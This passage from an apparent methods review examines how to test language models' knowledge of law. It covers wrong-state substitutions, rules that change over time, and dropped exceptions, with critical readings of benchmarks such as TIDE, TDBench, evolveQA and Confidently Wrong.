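| The same, but with every data book from 2018 to 2024 (main result) | 10 | 25 |
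| Excluding any number in the asked state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

The simplest count is three to five times the strictest one. It is 3.7 times the main result for Claude and 1.9 times the main result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The strictest count may not be the most accurate. Claude may have recalled Oklahoma's 2018 standard, Iowa's current one, or neither, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Each extra data book also adds numbers that a wrong answer can match by chance. Feng deliberately resolved these ties in favour of the state asked about, which keeps the count of substitutions low.

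Coincidence can also raise the count. An invented but plausible number has a fair chance of being some state's limit, because each question has 30 to 36 different correct values across the 51 jurisdictions and Feng counted matches both with and without the 5 points. Asking twice removes guesses that a model makes only once, but not those it makes every time. The paper has no estimate of how many matches would occur by chance, so the 25 and 10 are best read as counts of answers that look like substitutions.

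They are also weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse than Claude. Feng ran GPT-5.6 Sol at temperature 0, which makes its output less random, and its two responses agreed on 93 per cent of items. Claude ran at its default temperature, and its two responses agreed on only 77 per cent, so a substitution was less likely to appear in both. If a substitution in either response counts, the totals are 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 27 for Claude, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

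One possible explanation for the substitutions is that a limit the model has learned well for one state displaces a limit it has learned less well for another. Feng tested whether limits that a model had given correctly for their own state turned up as answers for others. Neither model showed a significant effect, but only 35 states had a unique value to trace, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

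The study covers one area of policy and one wording of the prompt. A model that could search the web or reason at length before answering might make different mistakes.

### Gaps in an official answer key

Feng's simplest count went wrong because it ignored the states' earlier limits. An official table can also omit current law, as Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. They tested STARA, a legal research tool that some of them had helped to develop, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench, and it scored 83 per cent. When they checked its apparent errors against the statutes, many turned out to be omissions by the Department of Labor's lawyers. For example, the department listed ten states that had, or had laws authorising, programmes that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. STARA found nine of these and five more, all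 of which the researchers confirmed. Correcting such omissions raised its accuracy to 92 per cent.

The researchers corrected the answer key only where STARA disagreed with it. The new score is therefore not comparable with those of two commercial tools, Westlaw AI (58 per cent) and Lexis+ AI (64 per cent), because the researchers did not do the same for answers from those tools that were marked wrong. Some of those answers may also have been correct.

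Westlaw AI found 91 per cent of the states where the answer was yes, but half of its yes answers were wrong, so answering yes for every state would have worked about as well.

### The same facts under three legal systems

Legal systems can differ by more than a single number. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 385 sets of facts that name no country, with the outcome of each under the law of China, California and Germany. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. The contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China and may need a legal representative's consent or later approval in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to void it.

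Models faced three tasks. They answered for one named jurisdiction, chose the option with the right combination of outcomes for all three, or matched each jurisdiction to its outcome from a pool of candidates. The scores, in per cent, included:

| Model | One jurisdiction | Right combination | All three matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
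| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 12.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have often learned the outcomes but can't match each one to its legal system. That would be the weakness a change of jurisdiction is meant to expose, but there are reasons to doubt the size of the gap.

The combination task seems too easy. On single-jurisdiction questions, Qwen3-8B was right about German law 57 per cent of the time, yet it chose the right combination, which includes the German outcome, 89 per cent of the time. The wrong options probably made the right one easier to identify.

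The matching task has the opposite problem. The researchers kept an item only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had independently agreed on its answer, and legal reviewers then checked it. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are successors to two of those models, so it would be strange if they had lost the ability to answer most of these items. GPT-5.6 also matched each individual jurisdiction correctly in 47 to 51 per cent of cases, barely more often than it got all three right. A model that confused California with Germany would still get China right. When GPT-5.6 made a mistake, it usually got all three wrong, which looks more like a problem with the answer format or the scoring, though the published scores can't confirm this.

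Citations were a clearer weakness. Even on single-jurisdiction questions, no model scored above 68 per cent for citing the right laws.

### Error rates in three cities

Testers may also want to know whether a model is less reliable on the law of some places than others. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested this using functionalism, an approach from comparative law that compares how legal systems solve the same practical problem. Comparing the model's knowledge of each place's statutes would not be fair, because the statutes differ in length and subject. They rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit to remove anything that pointed to a particular place. They then asked three models from late 2024 to identify and summarise the relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the law.

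| City | Any error (per cent) | Major error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45 | 24 |
| London | 55 | 37 |
| Sydney | 61 | 46 |

One scenario is a real version of the running example, in which a tenant is still waiting for a deposit 45 days after the lease ended. For Los Angeles, a model correctly gave California's deadline of 21 days but cited subsection (g) of the statute instead of (h). The lawyers recorded this as a minor error, and it would probably not matter to the tenant. The major errors are a better guide for readers who mainly want to know whether the rule is right.

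For Sydney, the models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times and made a mistake every time. For Australia's national Fair Work Act, the error rate was 39 per cent. Curran and colleagues suggest that the laws of smaller jurisdictions appear less often in training data, but they couldn't check this. They also didn't examine whether the errors came from the laws of other places, so we can't tell from these figures whether a tenant in Sydney was given London's law or an invented rule.

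Each model was sampled ten times, and its most common response was graded. Responses that recurred more often were less likely to contain an error. Feng's results are a reason not to rely too heavily on recurrence, since a model can also give the wrong state's number every time.

### When the question names no place

People often forget to mention where they live. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 prompts that name no country, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in both English and Chinese. They recorded which country's system each of the 2,520 responses was based on. When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5 per cent of responses to English prompts were based on the United States' system and 53.3 per cent of responses to Chinese prompts were based on China's.

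Those instructions discouraged the best response, which is to ask where the user lives or at least state the assumption. The two percentages therefore measure which country the models assume when they have to choose one. Without added instructions, more responses stayed general or compared several countries, but the prompt's language still had an effect. The four American models, for example, assumed the United States in 29 per cent of responses to English prompts and China in 43 per cent of responses to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed the same tendency.

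Language is some evidence of where a user lives, so the tendency is not unreasonable in itself. The harm comes when a response applies Chinese rules, without saying so, to someone who writes in Chinese but lives in Germany. Wang and Suresh did not measure how often that happens, or whether the responses were accurate for the country whose rules they applied. One person labelled all the responses, and a second agreed on 83 per cent of a sample of 150.

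This suggests adding two tests to a battery. The tester can delete the place from a question, as in "How long does a landlord have to return a deposit?", and expect the system to ask for it or state which place it has assumed. The tester can also keep "State A" and translate the rest of the question into another language. The translation is a control edit, because changing the language doesn't change State A's 30-day deadline.

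### Altering the law instead of the claim

All these experiments changed the question or claim and kept the law the same. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* reverses this by altering the legal text that a model reads. Its 1,127 multiple-choice questions ask how one piece of European Union law affects another. For each question, a language model rewrote the legal texts to suggest a wrong answer. It could change dates, territorial scope, exceptions or which law takes priority, or add distracting material.

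One question is about catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules for saithe, but an older one still governed herring. The altered version adds a sentence applying the new regulation to all fishing voyages and moves the provisions on herring elsewhere. As a result, the new rules appear to cover both fish.

The accuracy of the two strongest models, in per cent, was:

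| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original text | Gemini 2.5 Flash, altered text | GPT-OSS 120B, original text | GPT-OSS 120B, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.5 | 14.0 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| One law extends where another applies | 96.5 | 44.2 | 91.9 | 29.8 |
| One law extends how long another is valid | 100.0 | 7.0 | 98.8 | 7.5 |

The rows describe how the two original laws are related, and a question in either row may have had its dates, scope or anything else altered. The study has no separate results for each kind of alteration, so it doesn't show that models resist changes of scope better than changes of time.

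The low scores also need careful interpretation because the answer key still follows the original law. The instructions warned the models that details might be misleading, but a model could succeed only by recalling the real law or detecting that something in the text didn't fit. Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered 70.5 per cent of the questions correctly without any text, so the altered versions clearly caused it to get many questions wrong that it could otherwise answer correctly. This is a serious weakness in a model that answers questions by searching for sources of uncertain quality.

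A checker, by contrast, would be right to follow an altered source. To test whether a checker notices a change of scope, a tester should therefore alter the claim, not the source. If the source has to change, the tester must update the answer key to match.

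## Changing the date or time window

A claim can name the right state and still give the wrong rule, because the state's law changes over time. Claude's answer of 41 per cent for Oklahoma was correct in 2018, so it may have been this kind of mistake. To test for this, a tester keeps the place the same, changes the date and looks up which version of the rule applied then.

### The version in force

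*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that people overwrite from rules that they amend. An encyclopedia editor replaces the president's name when a country elects a new one, but a legislature changes a rule by publishing an amendment that specifies what it replaces and from what date. The old rule remains correct for the period when it was in force.

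The difference is partly in how people use the facts. It is still true that Barack Obama was president in 2010, but few people need to know that to settle a dispute. A court deciding a case about a tenancy that ended in 2022, however, needs the deposit rule from that year. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) points out that medicine also formalises many changes by updating its guidelines. An old guideline may still matter to someone judging a decision a doctor made while it was in force.

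Suppose that State A has changed its deposit deadline twice:

| In force from | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2016 | 21 days |
| 1 July 2020 | 45 days |
| 1 January 2025 | 30 days |

Let $d_1 < \dots < d_n$ be the dates on which the versions took effect and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ the deadlines they set. The version in force on date $t$ is the latest one that had taken effect by then:

$$v(t) = v_k, \quad \text{where } k = \max\{i : d_i \leq t\}.$$

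On 15 March 2022, the deadline was therefore 45 days. It was still 45 days on 31 December 2024 and became 30 days on 1 January 2025, so asking about both of those dates is a demanding test. No version in the table covers 2015, so the verdict on any claim about that year is "not established". The formula assumes that each version lasts until the next one starts. If State A had repealed its rule without replacing it, the table would also need an end date.

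Widening and narrowing work the same way for periods as for places. The claim "The deadline was 45 days throughout 2022 and 2023" is still supported if the tester narrows the window to 2022, but becomes false if the tester extends it to the end of 2025.

The tester also has to decide which date counts. A tenant may have signed the lease in 2019, moved out in December 2024 and asked for the deposit in January 2025, and each of those dates falls under a different version of the law. Amendments often include transitional provisions that determine which version applies, and the answer key has to follow them.

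### Four ways to change the date

| Kind of change | Question about State A | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit date | What was the deadline on 15 March 2022? | 45 days |
| Relative date | The deadline was 45 days in March 2022. What was it three years later? | 30 days |
| Date implied by context | A tenant moved out during the Rio Olympics. What was the deadline? | 21 days |
| Text from the wrong period | (The prompt contains only the 2020 version.) What was the deadline in March 2025? | 30 days, or that the text does not settle it |

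The explicit date is a baseline. A system that gets it right but fails on the relative date has trouble with the arithmetic or with applying the result. If a system fails only on the Olympics, it may lack the information about when they took place.

When the source text comes from the wrong period, the tester should add the dates it applied, such as "in force from 1 July 2020 to 31 December 2024". Without an end date, nothing in the 2020 version shows that State A later replaced it, so a checker that relies only on its source shouldn't be marked wrong for missing the change. With the dates added, the correct verdict on a 30-day deadline in March 2025 is "not established". If the source also includes the 2025 amendment, the verdict is "supported".

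### Customs rules in Bangladesh

Sobhani and colleagues built the TIDE benchmark from 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Most are short notifications that mix Bangla and English, and 97 per cent give dates in both the Bangla and Gregorian calendars. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the text, arranged related provisions into timelines and wrote 3,050 questions of eight types. Two customs experts rated about 95 per cent of the question-answer pairs fully correct and fixed or replaced the rest.

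Nine models answered the questions in three settings. They worked from memory, from about ten clauses that a search tool had retrieved, or from the full documents behind the answer. All the models could reason before answering. GPT-5.2 had the best overall average, with these scores in per cent:

| Task | Memory | Retrieval | Supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right document, code or date from four options | 69.6 | 84.5 | 91.9 |
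| Judge whether a statement is accurate | 58.6 | 83.7 | 80.3 |
| Put changes in chronological order | 25.7 | 31.4 | 66.2 |
| Apply one document to a scenario | 41.8 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| Apply several versions to a scenario | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Find the rule at a relative date | 11.1 | 32.4 | 59.7 |
| Explain how or why a rule changed | 28.0 | 48.6 | 61.0 |
| Resist a misleading passage | 1.8 | 21.5 | 26.7 |
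| Average | 35.4 | 57.1 | 68.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.0 per cent on relative dates, which the paper calls implicit, and Kimi K2.5 scored 27.6 per cent on misleading passages. The paper's abstract wrongly presents GPT-5.2's lower scores, 59.7 and 26.7 per cent, as the highest. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers scored chronological order with supplied text, so the 66.2 per cent may not be comparable with the other two figures in that row.

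The two scenario tasks give the clearest sign that versions cause difficulty. With the text supplied, all nine models scored 10 to 24 percentage points lower when they had to apply several versions than when one document was enough. However, the correct answers to the harder task are about twice as long, so part of the drop may come from having more to get right.

Retrieval adds a different problem, because the search tool matched meaning and ignored dates. One question asked which tariff code replaced 3204.13.00 in 2015. Kimi K2.5 answered correctly when given the right document. With retrieval, the search tool returned neighbouring orders instead, and Kimi replied that they contained no information about a replacement. Across all models, 17 per cent of items were correct with the supplied text but wrong with retrieval.

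Some of the errors may be specific to these documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly recalled that a set of rules came into force on 5 June 2016, but changed its answer to 2 June after reading the document, apparently because it misread the Bangla date.

### Rejecting the wrong version

Sobhani and colleagues conclude that models are much better at finding the right version of a law than at rejecting a wrong one. Their main evidence is the low scores on 116 misleading passages. These are short false statements rather than old versions of a law, so the task differs considerably from what its description suggests. One passage wrongly presents a 2017 order as the basis for duty concessions for makers of LED lamps. The order covered mobile phones, and the concessions for lamps came in 2022.

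The scores also understate how often the models resisted the false passages. With the correct documents in the prompt, the models gave the correct value in 66 per cent of cases and adopted the false one in 16 per cent, but their average score for fully correct answers was only 21 per cent. Much of the difference is probably because the scoring also requires the dates in the reference answer. The reference answer about LED lamps, for example, refers to documents from 2017, 2022 and 2024, so a model that rejected the false claim without giving those dates would not get full marks. Without any documents, the models adopted the false value in 65 per cent of cases, so following a false passage is a real problem when nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

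The task of judging statements points to the opposite weakness. Some of its statements had one altered detail, such as a date or a rate, and others were accurate. The averages across the nine models, in per cent, were:

| | Memory | Retrieval | Supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered statements that the models rejected | 78.9 | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| Altered statements where they also identified the error | 18.6 | 57.8 | 49.3 |
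| Accurate statements that they accepted | 30.8 | 69.3 | 64.2 |

Here the models rejected too many statements. From memory, they judged 56 per cent of the statements correctly, while a model that rejected every statement would have scored 52 per cent. Even when given the text, they rejected more than a third of the accurate statements.

The middle row is a reason to ask a system which part of a claim is wrong. According to one statement, the baggage rules of 9 June 2011 let customs officers randomly check up to 10 per cent of passengers in the green channel. The correct figure is 5 per cent. Working from memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the statement but identified the date as the error, although the date was correct. A test that recorded only verdicts would have counted this answer as correct.

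### A score that depends on the date

For free-form answers, three language models acted as judges. They decided by majority vote which of the reference answer's dates a response had matched and whether the rest of its meaning was correct, and a program turned their decisions into a score. Let $n$ be the number of dates in the reference answer and $m$ the number that the response gets right. Let $\mu$ be 1 if the meaning is correct and no date contradicts the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. In a slightly condensed form, the score is

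$$S = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } n = 0 \\ 0.5\,\dfrac{m}{n} & \text{if } m < n \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,\mu & \text{if } m = n \geq 1. \end{cases}$$

Applied to the deposit rule, this gives:

| Reference answer | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days since 1 January 2025 | 30 days since 1 July 2024 | 0 |
| 30 days since 1 January 2025 | 45 days since 1 January 2025 | 0.5 |
| 45 days from 1 July 2020, then 30 days from 1 January 2025 | 45 days from 1 July 2020, then 30 days from 1 January 2024 | 0.25 |

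The rule prevents a system from getting credit for the right deadline in the wrong period. That matters to a tenant who moved out in October 2024, because the response in the first row would lead them to expect the deposit after 30 days instead of 45. But a tenant who moves out today needs the current deadline and has little use for its start date. For that tenant, the rule scores a wrong response (0.5) above a helpful one (0).

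Half marks can also be easy to get. When a question uses an interval of whole years, only the year has to match, so a model that reads "2 June 2016" and "six years later" can get half the marks by adding six to 2016, without knowing any customs law. From memory, the models gave fully correct answers to between 4 and 12 per cent of the relative-date questions, and partial credit added another 10 to 25 points. The percentages in the earlier tables exclude partial credit, except in the row on identifying errors.

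Sobhani and colleagues found that answers with the right date and a wrong meaning fell from 35 per cent when a model worked from memory to 20 per cent when it was given the text. Answers with the right meaning and a wrong date rose from 2 to 10 per cent. The first kind of error was still twice as common, so the figures don't quite support their argument that once a model has the text, its remaining errors are mainly about dates.

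### Questions from a database of dates

Reporting separate scores for the answer and its dates avoids having to weigh one against the other. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with the benchmark TDBench in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*. They start from databases in which every row has a start and an end date. A program selects columns that determine a unique answer at any given time (for example, the state determines the deposit deadline) and writes a database query with a condition on the dates. GPT-4o translates the query into an ordinary question, and the database supplies the answer. When someone updates the database, the program can generate new questions and answers from it.

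Some of the questions concern laws on same-sex marriage. When Kim and colleagues asked eight models from 2022 to 2024 about the current law, the models gave the right answer in 83.5 per cent of cases on average, but got both the answer and its dates right in only 40.7 per cent. Granite 3.1 8B had the most correct answers, at 90.1 per cent, but got both right in only 28.6 per cent. These models are too old to show what current ones can do, but the gap shows that scoring answers alone can miss many errors about dates. A system that correctly gives State A's deadline as 30 days may still apply it to a tenancy from 2023 if it lacks the rule's start date.

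TDBench is particularly good for testing the edges of a window. Its conditions cover all 13 ways two periods can relate, such as one ending before the other starts or one containing the other. For example, a tester could ask which deadline State A introduced before 2021 and replaced after 2023. To find the answer, 45 days, the system has to check both ends of the period. Even when the prompt included the relevant rows, the models struggled more with conditions like this than with a simple "in 2025", and they handled start dates better than end dates.

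Some questions have no answer, such as which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. One model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 8 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B to 62 per cent for GPT-4o.

The program can also combine tables to write questions that imply a date through context, such as one about the president of the country that hosted the 1988 Summer Olympics. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages lowered the scores of four of the eight models on such questions. Kim and colleagues found that the passages were often relevant but from the wrong time. GPT-4's score fell from 67 to 35 per cent with retrieval, but rose to 92 per cent when the prompt told it to reason step by step.

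TDBench can't show whether a system can work out from legal texts which version of a rule was in force, because the database already gives the period in which each value was valid. It records no other dates. If State A's legislature passed the 30-day rule in September 2024, the database would have no column for that date, so TDBench could not test whether a system confuses the date a law was passed with the date it took effect.

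### Outdated answers about the present

A model answering from memory has no information about an amendment made after its training data ends. One TIDE question asks for the chronological order of three duty-free baggage allowances for airline crew. The allowance rose from 100 to 300 US dollars, then fell to 150 in June 2025. All nine models put the amounts in ascending order when answering from memory, and Sobhani and colleagues suggest that models treat such values as only ever rising. But Gemini 3.5 Flash has a reported knowledge cut-off of January 2025, so its training data probably didn't include the reduction. Eight of the nine models got the order right when given the documents.

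Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, avoid this problem by preparing a separate answer key for each cut-off date. Their benchmark, evolveQA, uses dated announcements from the cloud computing services Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, and World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. It contains between 717 and 922 questions, depending on the cut-off date. One question is how many Amazon regions support the search product Kendra. The answer was 4, then 5, then 7 in successive announcements.

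The 12 models answered from memory. On open questions, their accuracy in the three collections ranged from 12 to 51 per cent, and 23 to 55 per cent of their answers had once been correct but were outdated. Telling the models the current date generally didn't help. On multiple-choice questions, they scored between 53 and 76 per cent. Models that gave an outdated answer to an open question chose the current answer in the multiple-choice version 32 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the collection. Nakshatri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned the current answer but failed to recall it. Guessing would account for some of these correct choices.

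The choice of wrong options also matters. GPT-4.1 mini answered 63 per cent of all the Amazon questions correctly, but 48 per cent of those where a new fact had replaced an old one and the old one was among the options. A multiple-choice test of the deposit rule should therefore offer 45 days as a wrong answer, because an invented number such as 37 would be easier to reject.

evolveQA can show whether a model falls back on an old rule when someone asks about the present. It can't show whether the model knows when the old rule applied, since it has no questions about earlier dates and always marks the earlier answer as outdated. In TIDE, "45 days" would be the correct answer to a question about March 2022. A key with dates also remains correct after the next amendment, whereas a key to the current rule goes out of date.

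The researchers checked 100 items by hand and found that about 92 per cent of the answers in the key were correct and 80 per cent of the questions passed all three quality checks.

For comparison, Nakshatri and colleagues asked questions about unchanging facts from the same three collections, and the models usually did better on them. But the two sets cover different topics, so the changing facts may also have been more obscure. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, uses units that the reform left unchanged as a closer control. A tester can do the same with the deposit rule if the 2025 amendment changed the deadline but not the types of home covered. A system that takes the amendment into account should give a new deadline for March 2025 and the same list of homes as before.

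## Dropping the exceptions

A claim can have the right deadline for the right place and date and still be wrong about some tenants. "A landlord must return a deposit within 30 days" is correct for most tenants in State A but false for those who owe rent. A test with no questions about tenants who owe rent can't distinguish this claim from the full rule.

### One case for each exception

Exceptions often have exceptions of their own. Suppose that in State A a landlord must return the deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owes rent, but landlords can't use that exception against tenants over 70. Let $B$ mean that the tenant owes rent and $C$ that the tenant is over 70. The duty holds except when $B$ is true and $C$ is false:

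$$\text{duty} = \neg(B \land \neg C).$$

The four combinations give these results, with the errors in bold:

| Tenant | Full rule | Without the exception for arrears | Without the clause on tenants over 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owes nothing, aged 40 | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| Owes nothing, aged 75 | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| Owes rent, aged 40 | No duty | **Duty** | No duty |
| Owes rent, aged 75 | Duty | Duty | **No duty** |

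Deleting the exception for arrears also removes the effect of the age clause, which has nothing left to cancel. A tester can detect this change only with the 40-year-old in arrears, and can detect the deletion of the age clause alone only with the 75-year-old in arrears. These are discriminating cases, meaning that the full rule and the altered rule give different results for them. Tenants who owe nothing get the same result under every version, so testing more of them doesn't help.

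Dropping the exception for arrears makes the duty too broad, while dropping the clause on age makes the exception too broad and therefore the duty too narrow. A system that always answers "the landlord must return it" will get the 75-year-old right and the 40-year-old wrong.

Random sampling is a poor way to find such cases. If one tenant in ten owes rent and one in ten of those is over 70, only one case in 100 tests the age clause. A system that has lost the clause will still score about 99 per cent.

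In a longer chain, where each exception cancels the one before it, the case that tests the third exception is one where the first three apply and the fourth does not. A chain of five exceptions therefore needs six cases, one for each exception and one where none applies, instead of all 32 combinations.

When exceptions are independent, one can hide the loss of another. Suppose a landlord could also keep the deposit if the tenant had damaged the property. A tenant who owes rent and broke a window wouldn't show whether a system had lost the exception for unpaid rent, because the broken window alone lets the landlord keep the deposit. Testing for that loss requires a tenant who owes rent but has damaged nothing.

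### Applying, restating and noticing

A system can lose an exception in three different tasks:

| Task | What the system receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Applying | The full rule and a 40-year-old tenant who owes rent | Answer that the landlord has no duty to return the deposit within 30 days |
| Restating | The full rule and a request to summarise it | Include the exception in the summary |
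| Noticing | The full rule as the source and a claim without the exception | Return "contradicted" |

Applying or restating an exception tests a model that answers questions, while noticing that an exception is missing tests a model that checks claims. A model that drops the exception from a summary may still apply it correctly when asked about a tenant in arrears, so each task needs its own score.

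### A law for spacecraft crews

The most detailed evidence on applying exceptions comes from *Confidently Wrong*, by Paul Simpson, John Kozak and Lisa Doake. They wrote 225 scenarios about four sets of rules: two real requirements for British citizenship, an invented law on spacecraft crews, and an invented insurance clause modelled on those used in London. Each model received the full text of the rules and a list of facts, and had to decide whether the person or claim qualified. Only three of the eight models were tested on all four sets, and those three got every citizenship scenario right. The citizenship rules offer alternative ways to qualify but lack the deep chains of exceptions found in the other two sets.

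The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a licence. It exempts people aged 60 or over, but not on orbital missions. It also exempts anyone with 1,000 flight hours, whatever their age or mission. Let $A$ mean that an applicant meets the basic requirement, $B$ that they are 60 or over, $C$ that the mission is orbital, and $D$ that they have 1,000 hours. An applicant passes if

$$A \lor (B \land \neg C) \lor D.$$

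Testing the 1,000-hour exemption requires an applicant for whom $D$ is true and the other two routes fail, such as a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. Models failed this scenario most often. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 accepted the applicant every time.

Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. The researchers ran each of its seven failures ten more times, and it was wrong in all 70 attempts. Taking a majority vote over several attempts would therefore not have helped. The researchers calculate that the model's chance of success on each attempt was probably below 4.2 per cent, using

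$$1 - 0.05^{1/70} \approx 0.042.$$

This treats the 70 attempts as independent, although they were repeats of only seven scenarios. It shows that these failures were stable, but not how often the model would fail on other laws.

The failures may not all have had the same cause. One rejected applicant was 60 years old and had 999 hours, a licence and an orbital mission. This applicant met the basic requirement and needed no exemption, but Opus may have treated the loss of the age exemption as a ban on flying. A tester who counted every error in the set as a dropped exception would miss this difference.

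All three researchers are affiliated with Aethis, which develops a rule engine that the study presents as an alternative to language models. The engine got all 225 scenarios right, but its own rules served as the answer key, so this is not evidence that it interprets laws correctly. A fairer comparison used 949 questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. With Sonnet 4.6 extracting the facts, the engine scored 94.8 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent for Sonnet alone and 92.6 per cent for Opus 4.7.

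### A prompt that overcorrected

The researchers tried to fix Opus 4.6's errors by prompting it to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. False rejections fell from seven to four, but false acceptances rose from zero to 20, so the model's correct answers fell from 61 to 44 out of 68. It now wrongly accepted people with 499 flight hours or an expired medical certificate, and people on orbital missions who relied on the age exemption.

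If the test had contained only applicants who qualify only through an exemption, the new prompt would have looked like an improvement. Each such case therefore needs a similar one that narrowly misses the exemption. For the 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, this could be the same person with 999 hours.

A better prompt might avoid the trade-off. The researchers tested only one prompt systematically. They planned to compare three others, including one with worked examples, but had not done so by July 2026.

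### The April replication

When the researchers repeated the test in April 2026, six of Opus 4.6's seven failures had disappeared, while Sonnet 4.6 had two more failures than before:

| Model | Spacecraft scenarios correct in March | Spacecraft scenarios correct in April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 of 68 |
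| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | Not tested |

Opus 4.6 had the same name in both months, and the researchers say they used the same prompt and test software. They conclude that the model changed without notice. This is plausible, since failures that occurred 70 times out of 70 are unlikely to vanish by chance. Such a change would also make scores from different months hard to compare.

A fault in the software is harder to rule out, because the researchers had found one before. An early version of the study scored GPT-5.3 at 27 per cent on 11 insurance scenarios with chains of exceptions, but the software had cut off some responses and marked them wrong. The corrected score was 64 per cent. The researchers also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of the same 11 scenarios right at low reasoning effort. It got all 11 right in a new run, and no saved program reproduced the original result.

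### Separating a lost exception from a misread threshold

The insurance scenarios show how a tester can locate an error by changing one condition at a time. The policy doesn't normally cover "access damage", which is damage done to reach a defective part. Projects worth at least £100 million get this cover back, unless the defect was in the design. Projects worth at least £500 million are free of that restriction. Four of the scenarios about access damage illustrate this:

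| Project value | Defect in | Covered? | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 million | Materials | Yes | The extra cover for large projects |
| £200 million | Design | No | The restriction on design defects |
| £500 million | Design | Yes | The lifting of that restriction, at its threshold |
| £800 million | Design | Yes | The lifting of that restriction, well above its threshold |

In March, GPT-5.4 got the £500 million case wrong and the other three right. It had probably read "at least £500 million" as "more than £500 million". Its correct answer in the £800 million case showed that it had not ignored the last clause. Without that case, the mistake would have looked like a dropped exception. In April, GPT-5.4 got the £500 million case right too.

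By then several models had perfect scores on the insurance scenarios, so the researchers wrote 20 harder ones. Opus 4.7 got 18 right and Sonnet 4.6 got 19. GPT-5.4 got 19 at its default setting, where it answered without extended reasoning, and 20 at low reasoning effort.

The three configurations that made mistakes all failed the same scenario. They approved a claim for access damage on a £200 million project. The project was large enough for the extra cover, but the claim had already failed an earlier condition. This is only one scenario, and its expected answer comes from Simpson, who is not a lawyer, and was not checked by an insurance professional. However, the policy text explicitly describes this gap in cover, which makes an error in the answer key less likely.

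### Exceptions in a list of 200 rules

All these scenarios gave the model one short set of rules. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a harder task. Each of its 96 questions describes a situation that calls for five rules, which the model must find in a list of 200 before explaining its answer. The researchers took simple "if ... then" rules from government reports, contracts, how-to guides and books, and made them more complex in five steps. The last step could add an exception, a conflict with another requirement, or a priority that nothing can override.

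On average, the models correctly applied 34.6 per cent of the rules with an exception, the lowest figure among the six kinds of change. The figure was 40.6 per cent for rules with a priority and 42.7 per cent for rules with a conflict. A rule that the model never cited counts as a failure, so a low figure could mean that models overlooked the rules or that they misunderstood them.

In a separate analysis, 70 per cent of all answers failed the part of the marking scheme that covers exceptions and conflicts. Among the 291 answers that cited all five relevant rules, 57 per cent still failed it. Finding the rules therefore seems to be only a small part of the difficulty.

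The scores are much lower than those in *Confidently Wrong*, even though three of the models are the same. GPT-5.4, for example, got every spacecraft scenario right. One likely reason is that an answer gets either full marks or nothing for how it handles exceptions and conflicts. The questions also require a model to carry conclusions from one rule to the next. Average scores fell from 68 out of 100 when the longest chain of reasoning had two steps to 31 when it had four. A score for exceptions in a long rulebook is therefore not comparable with one for a single statute.

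Yu and colleagues turned off reasoning wherever they could, so models that reason before answering might do better. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did the marking. Its total scores agreed fairly well with human markers' scores (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84), but the published comparison doesn't cover the marks for exceptions separately.

### Restating a policy as rules

An organisation that wants software to enforce a policy first has to turn the text into precise rules, and an exception lost at this stage affects every later decision. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) had language models do this for four documents: parts of the EU's AI Act, a US framework for managing AI risks, the privacy rule for American health data, and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. The models had to record each requirement, its conditions and its exceptions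 separately. Human annotators did the same, and the researchers compared the two versions.

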